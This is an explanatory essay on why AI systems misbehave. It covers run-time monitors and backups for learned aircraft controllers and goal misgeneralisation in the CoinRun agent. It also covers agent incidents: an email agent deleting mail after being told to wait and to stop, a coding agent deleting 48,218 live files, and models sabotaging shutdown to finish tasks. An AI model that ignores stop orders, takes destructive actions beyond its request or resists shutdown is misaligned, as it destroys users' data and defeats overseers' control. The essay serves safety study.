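Cofer's team followed an early version of a drone standard from the standards organisation ASTM International. In the current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the 10 m of the taxiing example would be a "predefined bound" and the 5 m a "trigger threshold". Designers must account for every delay between the first sensor reading and the end of the recovery. They should also set an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent rapid switching back and forth between controllers.

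The standard also defines where the protection applies. If D_M is the set of conditions in which the monitors can detect misbehaviour, and D_R is the set in which a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, the protected set is

D = D_M ∩ D_R.

A designer must ensure that the system operates only inside D. For the taxiing aircraft, a stretch of runway where GPS is unreliable and dirt hides the centreline might fall outside D_M, and a patch of ice might fall outside D_R. The monitor and backup therefore limit the aircraft's operating domain, even if the network performs well in a wider range of conditions.

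ASTM counts any violation of the predefined bound as a failure of the run-time assurance system. If the aircraft passes 10 m, its maker can't just blame the learned controller, because the system was meant to contain that controller's mistakes. The failure to contain them must have come from the monitor, the switch, the backup or the choice of operating conditions.

Run-time assurance appeals to manufacturers partly because they can update the learned controller after certification with less work to recertify the aircraft. This could tempt a company to install a poor controller and rely on the monitor, so ASTM advises designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for good design. Even with a perfect backup, a poor controller would be annoying to use because the backup would keep interrupting.

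### The reason for the misbehaviour

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives possible causes of a taxiing aircraft leaving the runway, including a controller that steers away from the centreline when it shouldn't and hidden centreline markings. The controller's error would probably be a requirement breach, while hidden markings might put the aircraft outside its operating domain. A monitor that switches at 5 m responds to both in the same way.

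The run-time assurance system would respond the same way if the controller had "refused" to follow the centreline. The closest case to real defiance is probably a controller that an attacker has taken over, and *S3A* (2012) applied Simplex to protect a system from malware in its complex controller. In ASTM's own example, the untrusted controller is a human pilot. An automatic system on US Air Force F-16s takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and returns control once the aircraft is clear. The pilot may be disoriented or unconscious, and the system doesn't have to determine which.

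A limit on outcomes can therefore protect people before anyone knows whether a controller erred or disobeyed. Engineers still need to find the cause afterwards to choose the right repair.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data. It could warn earlier, while the aircraft is still on the centreline. But it doesn't measure how well the network performs, and a network may handle an unfamiliar image well or a familiar one badly.

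*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the declared limits. The unfamiliar-input monitor checked for extreme values of brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. The model monitor checked for unusual activity inside the network. By a strict standard of accuracy, the network alone was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images. The percentages below are derived from the paper's results.

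| Monitor | Images rejected | Network's errors caught | Rejected images on which the network was wrong | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Domain | 20.5% | 23% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 19.1% | 20% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Model | 10.6% | 20% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half the network's errors, but they also rejected correct outputs for 31.1% of all images. The unfamiliar-input monitor did little better than rejecting images at random, which would have caught errors 20.2% of the time. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, so better ones may exist, but they consider the resulting availability too low for safety-critical use.

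The unfamiliar-input monitor did much better on some images that the researchers had deliberately degraded. It rejected every image with medium or heavy defocus blur and so caught every error, but it caught only about 16% of the errors on images with medium blur that imitates frosted glass. Its usefulness thus depends on whether the change affects one of the four properties it measures.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper objection to detectors that rely on a classifier's internal features or uncertainty. A classifier learns only the differences that help it separate its training categories. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so it represented them similarly. A detector based on its features scored 0.537 on a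 scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues argue that larger models and more training data do not remove the problem.

This objection doesn't apply directly to a monitor that measures the raw image's brightness, but such a monitor would be unlikely to detect a dog either.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms if the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose a system spends one minute in 10,000 outside its domain. A detector catches 95% of those minutes and also raises an alarm in 1% of ordinary minutes. Over 10,000 minutes, it will raise an average of 0.95 true alarms and 99.99 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is correct is

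0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%.

Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of alarms that are correct only to about 1%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 ordinary minutes to about one in 10,500. Requiring two such detectors to agree would make 47% of alarms correct, but only if their errors were independent, and two detectors that use the same camera will often react to the same glare.

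The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. A taxiing aircraft could slow down unnecessarily every 100 minutes without much harm. Abandoning a landing that often would be unacceptable, and a pilot who received the alarms would soon learn to ignore them. Cofer's system relies on position monitors to enforce the safety limit. Its detector checks whether the images resemble the training data, which helps the aircraft resume after a slowdown or halt.

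### What European regulators ask for

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that regulators also ask what the system should not be used for, and how its operator will detect changes in the data or unexpected behaviour after deployment.

These requirements are not yet final. EASA published its first detailed proposal on November 10, 2025, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward,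 and to advanced automation that may operate with no person present.

EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define the domain, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method. The runway experiment shows why developers might need one. Only about 64% of an existing set of 12,212 training images fell inside the domain that Dario and colleagues had declared.

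Pilots may also resist trusting a monitor instead of understanding the controller. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, objects to "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Simplex partly addresses this objection, because people need to understand only the monitor and the backup to know that the aircraft will stay within its limits. But they would still not know what the controller will do inside those limits, which matters to a pilot who has to work with it.

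### Where the limits and backups run out

Distance from a centreline is easy to monitor because GPS can measure it without the network. The rule "Stay 20 m away from other vehicles" is as easy to state, but the monitor has to find the vehicles, which may require another neural network. Dario and colleagues note that complex vision tasks often have no straightforward alternative to such networks. Cofer also questions whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tries to extend the architecture to perception by having the learned and safety components cooperate, but someone still has to establish which objects the safety component can reliably detect.

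The backup assumes that the system moves as its designers expected. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that Simplex may not work after physical damage, because this assumption no longer holds. If a burst tyre halves the backup's ability to steer, the aircraft in the example might need 4 m instead of 2 m to correct its course, and a switch at 5 m would be too late. Taxiing is also an easier case, because an aircraft on the ground can usually stop safely. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and the robotaxis in San Francisco showed that stopping on a road can do harm. A software agent that deletes files may have no equivalent of the 5 m mark, so a limit has to block the deletion before it begins.

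Finally, a limit protects only against the harm it describes. An aircraft could follow the centreline perfectly and taxi onto a runway where another aircraft is landing. The monitor in the example would not intervene, because the aircraft would never come near the 5 m threshold. Engineers could add a rule about runway entry, but only if they anticipated the problem. Limits are much less reliable when a controller steers skilfully to the wrong place than when it steers badly.

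## A game agent that ran past the coin: competent pursuit of the wrong aim

A learned system can act skilfully and consistently against its designers' wishes without disobeying anyone. The standard example is a game-playing agent trained to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it and carried on to the end. The agent still avoided obstacles and had no instruction to disobey, so this was neither an ordinary breakdown nor insubordination. Many AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, would still call the agent misaligned.

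### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents handle levels they have not seen before. A character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right. Touching any obstacle between them kills the character, and the coin is the only source of reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used the game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to test what an agent had learned to pursue. They trained a neural network to play from the screen image, using 100,000 computer-generated levels and 200 million time steps. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then ran the trained agent on levels where the coin was in a random, reachable place. The agent generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

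The success rate alone could easily have hidden this, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more often than a crude program that only moved right, with random jumps (55.50%). The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters. In one level, the coin was in plain view behind the trained agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

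Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the agent was heading for the end wall, where the coin used to be, or moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

The training method used an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was present. So the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall. The agent therefore probably had no single stored aim that an investigator could have compared with the designers' aim.

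### Two aims that earned the same reward

Let *R* be the reward for getting the coin, and *R′* an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. On every training level,

*R* = *R′*.

Training adjusted the network according to the reward it earned, and moving right earned the same reward as seeking the coin, so the rewards could not favour either aim. The network learned whichever aim was easier to learn, which Langosco and colleagues think was moving right. The two aims led to different behaviour only when someone moved the coin.

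The agent became much better at pursuing the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels. In a set of 100,000 levels, that would be 2,000. If an agent that runs right misses about 41% of randomly placed coins, as Armstrong's did, it would lose the reward in roughly 820 levels, or less than 1% of the full set. Another 100,000 levels with the coin at the end would not have given the agent evidence that running right can miss the coin.

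Armstrong and colleagues tried asking a person instead. Their algorithm used the new levels, without any reward from them, to generate two hypotheses about what the original reward had been for. A person then chose between two pictures, one for each hypothesis. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary and the experiment covered only one game, but it shows that the agent had been missing little information about the intended goal.

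The coin agent could not have been insubordinate, because it had no way of receiving an instruction. Its only input was the screen, and the reward was a number that the training algorithm used to adjust the network. Training on more varied levels changed the agent's behavior, which a stricter order could not have done.

How to classify the behaviour depends on what the designers had declared. If they had specified that the agent must collect the coin wherever it was, running past it was a requirement breach. If they had declared that the agent was only for levels with the coin at the end, running past it was out-of-domain behaviour.

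### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, a term they took from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*. By the latter's definition, it occurs when three things are true in the new situation:

- The system has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with that goal.
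- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

A system is "capable" of a task here if engineers could tune it to do the task well more quickly than they could train it from scratch. Its behaviour is "consistent with" a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to "desire" it.

The first condition excludes systems that just break. Shah, Varma and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was an ordinary failure. When they swapped the expert for a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and lost so many points that it would have scored better by standing still. A competent system with the wrong aim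 can therefore do more harm than one that breaks down.

This agent looks more defiant than the one in CoinRun because it could observe its score falling, but a falling score is not an order to stop. In training, following the partner had been a good way to earn points, and the agent had not learned to stop following a bad partner.

Another of their examples did involve an instruction. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of simple sums with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asked for the missing values and then answered. The prompt also told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher responded, "What's 6?" This was a requirement breach, because Gopher did not follow an instruction that covered the case. A simpler explanation than refusal is that it was imitating the examples, since the computer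 began by asking a question in every one.

The term is easy to stretch. Armstrong and colleagues, citing the Tempe crash, include a self-driving car that hits a jaywalking pedestrian among the results of training on an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. The NTSB's findings don't fit this description well. Much of the car's behaviour followed rules that Uber's engineers had written, and the car lost track of where Herzberg was going, so it wasn't competently pursuing a wrong aim.

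### Misalignment and mistakes according to Google DeepMind

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make a different main distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, their plan for managing the risks of very capable AI. They separate misalignment, in which a system "knowingly" causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, in which it causes harm without knowing that it will.

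They define this knowledge by the reasons for the harmful output. The output is misaligned if it has "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor in the system or its training process, which the system could in principle predict. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. Suppose an AI system makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the system. The harm depends on a fact the system lacked, so the joke is a mistake.

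This sense of "knowing" is very broad. A language model that can't state the factor that influenced it still counts as knowing if researchers could train a probe, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity, to predict that factor. Shah, Irpan and colleagues include "instinctive" biases, and cases where training has taught a model to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good. They compare these with a person's unconscious biases. By this standard, a loan-assessment model that marks down minority applicants does so knowingly.

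The coin agent counts as misaligned if we imagine that its behaviour did some harm. The coin was on the screen, so the failure was not due to a missing fact about the agent's surroundings. The agent ran past the coin because of a tendency it acquired in training, which its designers would not endorse. Shah, Irpan and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation as one of two sources of misalignment. The other is specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in the reward or training data.

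| Case | Did the system lack a relevant outside fact? | DeepMind's category, if harm results | Insubordination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke at a funeral | yes | mistake | no |
| Agent runs past a visible coin | no | misalignment | no, because it had no instruction |
| Loan model marks down minority applicants | no | misalignment | not without evidence that it understood a rule against this |
| Agent reads a ban on deleting files, understands it and deletes them anyway | no | misalignment | yes, if it could have complied and nothing excused it |

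The line DeepMind draws is practical because its researchers group risks by what would reduce them. More information about the user would have prevented the funeral joke, but the coin agent needed different training because a sharper picture of the coin would not have helped it. The researchers also want overseers to learn everything a model "knew" when it produced an output, so it makes sense to include biases that the model cannot report.

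But the word "knowingly" is misleading outside this setting. A lawyer or journalist who reads that a system knowingly caused harm will imagine something much closer to the last row of the table than to the second. The same paper describes the AI as "an adversary" in cases of misalignment. That assumption is useful for designing safeguards, but it poorly describes a network that had learned to move right.

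The two papers also seem to disagree about whether the coin agent had a good specification, although Rohin Shah is the first author of both. The 2022 paper describes goal misgeneralisation as possible even with a correct specification, while the 2025 paper attributes it to underspecification. Both descriptions fit CoinRun. The reward function gave the right score for every possible position of the coin, but the network learned only from the scores on its training levels, and those did not determine which aim it would learn.

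### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The coin agent made the same error every time it reached the permeable wall. Many AI failures are less regular, and a model that gets a question wrong may get it right on the next attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error of language models was of each kind, using the formula

error = bias² + variance.

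Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is called the error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

It runs from 0, when all the error is consistent, to 1, when all of it is scatter. Suppose that the wall is 10 m to the right of the coin, and that an agent should finish at the coin:

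| Where the agent finishes | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always at the wall | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| half the time at the wall, half the time at the coin | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0.5 |
| half the time 10 m too far right, half the time 10 m too far left | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs that unit tests could check, and questions about AI safety. They generally sampled each model at least 30 times per question.

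Their clearest finding was that inconsistent error made up a larger share of total error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning often means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer-than-median reasoning were less consistent in their errors, although they were about as accurate.

The results for larger models were mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but less consistent or about the same on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the correct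 goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

Averaging *E* independent answers reduces the variance to 1/*E* of that of a single answer and leaves the bias unchanged. This works for exam questions, but it doesn't help once an agent has deleted a file.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI systems will probably fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion drew considerable criticism. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected that the paper switched between the technical and ordinary meanings of "incoherence". In the technical sense, a model can have high error-incoherence while making hardly any errors. RobertM also argued that the results did not justify the paper's conclusions about future systems.

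In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's authors agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein, another author, defended the measurements as better evidence about future systems than thought experiments. He added that a secretly scheming model would show up in the analysis as bias, because it would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome.

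*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about length. A short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two answer choices, while a longer one can make more of them look plausible, so the pattern could come from the questions rather than the models. According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the measure also combines failures with different causes that need different repairs.

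For goal misgeneralisation, the more important limit is that the analysis can find bias only under the conditions tested. The coin agent reliably reached the coin on its training levels, so this analysis would have found little bias there. The bias appeared only after someone moved the coin. Hägele and colleagues also believe that their tasks involved no meaningful flaw in the training objective, and they warn that with such a flaw, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve.

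### Why consistency does not show defiance

A consistent error is not by itself a sign of intention, even if a system does the same unwanted thing 114 times out of 114. A calculator with a faulty multiplication table is perfectly consistent, and so was Uber's rule that suppressed braking for one second. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that, by the paper's definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is extremely coherent.

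Inconsistency doesn't rule out defiance either. Suppose an agent has a rule to follow and breaks it in a proportion *p* of its runs. Score each breach as 1 and each compliant run as 0, so that the target is 0. Then the bias² is *p*², the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the two add up to an error of *p*. The error-incoherence is therefore

*p*(1 − *p*) / *p* = 1 − *p*.

For a single yes-or-no rule, then, the measure is just the agent's compliance rate. An agent that deliberately broke the rule in three runs out of ten would score 0.7, and so would an agent that misread it in three runs out of ten. To tell them apart, an investigator needs evidence about what each agent understood when it acted.

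### A target fixed beforehand

Every term in this analysis depends on knowing what the system should have done. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that people often decide this only after seeing the result. Intentions can't be observed directly, and "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal or an outcome that someone would have approved of. If nobody has specified the intention in advance, almost any harm can later be called "unintended", and misalignment becomes an explanation for every failure.

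Großmann compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what someone could have known at the time. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. People might reasonably have thought the system was aligned with their intentions. If Transformers later did severe harm to society, the system would count as misaligned in retrospect under a test based on consequences, although nothing about it had changed. Chance can also lead an aligned system to do harm or a misaligned one to do none.

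This objection largely doesn't apply to CoinRun, because the game's reward had been for the coin since 2018. It does apply to another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was an error depends on whether its designers cared about colour or shape, which training had not distinguished. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines. A designer who decides this after watching the agent can count its choice as right or wrong at will.

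Großmann uses the point to support a much larger claim, that alignment with human values is not well defined. The narrower objection is sound whether or not one accepts that claim, but it affects "misaligned" more than "insubordinate". Someone who accuses a system of insubordination has to produce an instruction, even an ambiguous one, that was in force before the act, so they cannot invent it afterwards.

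### Goal misgeneralisation in general-purpose models

It is unclear how often today's general-purpose models fail as the coin agent did. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the research, found "little evidence" that goal misgeneralisation was then a major cause of misalignment in such models. That finding dates from January 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), again described it as one way misalignment can arise, but did not estimate how common it was.

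Both editions retell the CoinRun experiment and describe the agent as returning to the coin's old location. The test with the permeable wall suggests an even simpler aim, because the agent kept going after it reached that location. Even in a small game, it is easy to attribute a more sensible aim to an agent than its behaviour supports.

The 2025 edition describes the evidence on whether the problem will grow as mixed. More feedback and more varied examples usually reduce errors of generalisation, as they did in CoinRun. But a more capable system can misgeneralise in ways that a simple one cannot. The edition compares this to a dog that is scolded for jumping on the sofa and learns to stay off only while its owner is at home. An AI system that could tell when people were watching might likewise learn to follow a rule only then. Its behaviour would be much harder to distinguish from disobedience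 than the coin agent's, particularly if it had also received the rule in words.

The same edition suggests that goal misgeneralisation may explain why users can manipulate general-purpose models into helping with harmful requests. A model might have learned to refuse such requests only in the forms that appeared in its safety training. It would then obey a user who made the same request in an unfamiliar form, contrary to its designers' intentions.

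## Deleted mail, deleted files and shutdown tests: why agents broke rules they had been given

The coin agent could not disobey, because nobody could give it an instruction. Language-model agents take instructions in plain words, so they can disobey, but disobedience probably does not explain the three cases here. An email agent deleted messages after its user told it to wait for approval, probably because that rule had dropped out of the text the model was working from. A coding agent that was supposed to refresh a test copy erased the original files, likely because it was mistaken about what was on the disk. In laboratory tests, models avoided a shutdown that their instructions told them to allow, likely because that instruction conflicted with another and nobody had said which took priority.

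### An inbox agent that stopped waiting

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that an AI agent had deleted email from her inbox. She was using OpenClaw, software that runs AI agents on the user's own computer. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, she had asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to".

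The agent began deleting anyway. Yue's screenshot shows that between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, and told it twice to stop. It went on issuing commands, one with a note about discarding everything older than February 15 that was not on a "keep list". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

It is unclear how much email the agent deleted. Fortune (2026) reported that it deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported hundreds of deleted emails.

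Yue blamed a process called compaction. A language model works from a text of limited length, its context window, which holds the user's instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the agent's tools have returned. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the software replaces the older messages with a summary when a conversation nears the limit, and keeps the full conversation on disk. On its next turn, the model sees only the summary and the recent messages. Compaction happens automatically unless the user turns it off.

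Some invented numbers show why a large inbox matters. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and an average email takes up 500. A test inbox of 50 emails needs 25,000 tokens, so the software never compacts anything. A real inbox of 5,000 emails needs 2.5 million, which means compacting about a dozen times. Yue gave her rule at the start, so it would have been among the first things the software summarised. If each summary keeps the rule with probability *q*, the chance that it survives *k* compactions is

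*q*ᵏ.

With *q* = 0.95 and *k* = 12, that is about 54%. Once a summary omits the rule, the agent can recover it only by going back to the record on disk.

Yue had used the same instruction on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Those weeks probably gave her no evidence about the effects of compaction, just as the coin agent's training levels gave no evidence about which goal it had learned.

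### How firmly the cause is established

Compaction is a plausible explanation, but it comes from Yue herself, and CoClaw, a community archive about OpenClaw, notes that the public record does not independently confirm it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes the explanation to her, and describes the agent only as having "tried" to delete her emails.

When someone suggested that other instructions might have told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. VelvetShark, an OpenClaw maintainer, explains that instructions in certain files survive compaction, while instructions typed into the chat do not. If Yue missed an instruction to be proactive in one of those files, it could have remained in effect after her newer instruction to wait was lost.

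Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop. Those messages were only minutes old, and OpenClaw keeps recent messages intact. The software may have held them back from the model until the agent finished what it was doing. Or the model may have received them and carried on, which would be much closer to insubordination. The screenshot doesn't show which happened, because it includes Yue's messages but not the model's input before each command.

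The agent probably no longer had the approval rule when it broke it, so breaking it was not insubordination. It is unclear whether the agent's response to the stop orders was insubordination.

Even if Yue is right about compaction, that would not excuse the product, because somebody designed a summariser that could drop a prohibition while keeping the task it limited. The model may have kept its narrow contract, given the text it received, but the system that includes the summariser did not. Waymo's service was in a similar position when its car acted on a wrong answer sent from Michigan.

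### A test copy full of links

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. The job that went wrong was to update a copy of the project. The fullest account is by Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*:

1. The agent found that the existing script could not update the copy in place.
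2. It wrote a script of its own to delete the old copy first.
3. The old copy contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another place on the disk.
4. The script did not delete the junctions themselves. It went through them and deleted the files on the other side.

Suppose `copy\data` is a junction to `project\data`. Removing the junction itself doesn't harm the project. But `copy\data\prices.csv` and `project\data\prices.csv` are paths to the same file, so a script that deletes the first also deletes the second.

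The script's log lists 55,550 deletions, 7,332 of them in the old copy. By the developer's count, the other 48,218 (87%) were live files. They included the folder where Git, which tracks changes to code, stored the project's history. The developer had no other up-to-date copy. The script had finished before the agent reported that it had broken something.

These figures come from the developer, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* adds that the developer's original Reddit post has disappeared. The mechanism, at least, is a familiar hazard of deleting folders by script.

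If the account is right, the agent meant to delete the old copy and was wrong about what the copy contained. This was a requirement breach because the request covered only the copy, and the agent could have complied by removing the junctions without following them. Nothing suggests it knew it was deleting originals. A firmer order to leave the originals alone probably wouldn't have helped, because the agent would have believed it was obeying.

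By Shah, Irpan and colleagues' definition, this was a mistake, because the agent lacked a fact about the outside world. But the agent was also careless. Windows can list the junctions in a folder, so the fact was easy to find, and a careful programmer would check for junctions before deleting a folder tree. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent completed most of its other work on the project, which analysed historical stock-options data.

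Agents have confused one directory with another in several other cases. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model tried to set the variable that names the user's home directory to a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory. Thibault Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake" in a summary of the investigation quoted in Willison (2026).

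That phrase is convenient for a company whose product has deleted its customers' files. But Sottiaux also said the deletions usually happened when the user had given the agent full access, with no sandbox (a barrier around what its commands can reach) and no automatic review. Users and investigators can check those conditions without judging whether the model was honest.

### Shutdown tests and the missing priority

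Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. Many readers took this as a sign that the models wanted to survive. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, rebuilt the test to find out whether the instructions could explain the sabotage, and described the results in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*.

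The model had to request maths problems one at a time until it received a message that there were no more, and then submit its answers. With the third problem came a warning that the next request would shut the model down. A model that complied would therefore never submit anything. The team varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| What the instructions contained | Runs in which Gemini complied |
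|---|---|
| The task only | 7% |
| The task, plus notice that a shutdown message might come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| The same, but with compliance ranked above every other instruction | 100% |
| The same ranking, plus a statement that a newer model would replace this one, which would be wiped | 100% |
| The task only, with the shutdown moved to after the answers were in | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in tests of 500 runs.

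In the runs that produced the 7%, nobody had told the model to accept a shutdown, so it broke no instruction by looking for a way to finish. The Google DeepMind team also used a strict measure, counting a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request another problem. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage as a failure. A model that briefly looked around and then complied would fail the Google DeepMind test but pass Palisade's.

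The 84% figure matters more because the model disobeyed an explicit instruction in the other 16% of runs. Its written reasoning in those runs included the need to complete its main task, or at least keep the answers it already had. The same user had given it both orders without ranking them. Once the ranking was explicit, the model no longer resisted, even when it faced replacement. The team concluded that the test was poor evidence of a survival drive and pointed more to accidents from ambiguous instructions than to a model with its own agenda.

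Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may simply have come from an instruction in the new wording to keep requesting problems. The team added it because the model sometimes did nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Those runs had counted as failures even though the inaction was an attempt to comply.

A perfect score also doesn't rule out rare failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The team accepts that some resistance might reappear with more runs or a modified test.

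### Was the original wording really ambiguous?

Critics think the instruction in the 84% condition was clear enough. Suppose a teacher sets a maths quiz and tells the pupils that if anyone comes to take their pens, they must allow it. A pupil who hid the pen to finish the quiz could hardly claim the instruction was unclear. People ordinarily read a specific exception as overriding the general task, and the notice about shutdown had no purpose except as an exception.

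However, the model may have taken the shutdown warning as part of the puzzle, as it might be in an escape room, because the problems were trivially easy and the warning was dramatic. Google DeepMind used Gemini 2.5 Pro itself to search the model's reasoning for this possibility, and people checked a sample of its classifications. The possibility came up in 33% of the non-compliant runs without advance notice and 89% of those with advance notice.

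This makes plain defiance a less likely explanation. But the model had read the instruction and found a reason to think it might not be meant seriously, and an agent that reasoned this way about a genuine order to stop would do the same damage as a defiant one.

A reader in the discussion under Google DeepMind's post raised a different objection, that the task itself gives a system a motive to resist shutdown. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off, so a capable system may resist shutdown without valuing its survival for its own sake. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals can make the same intermediate steps useful. On this view, the explicit ranking outweighed the motive but did not remove it.

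One of the researchers replied by distinguishing two versions of this idea. A model might resist because being shut down would stop it from doing the particular task it was given, or because training has made it tend to preserve itself whatever the task. The first, narrower version is enough to explain the results.

The two sides agree that the model resisted for the sake of its task, but disagree about how reassuring the fix is. The critic expected that developers could not keep adding a separate instruction for each unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's successful instruction explicitly mentioned the shutdown, so the experiment doesn't show whether a broader rule, such as "respect your user's control over you", would work in a conflict that nobody had foreseen. Anyone deploying an agent would need to test such a rule to know how far the fix extends.

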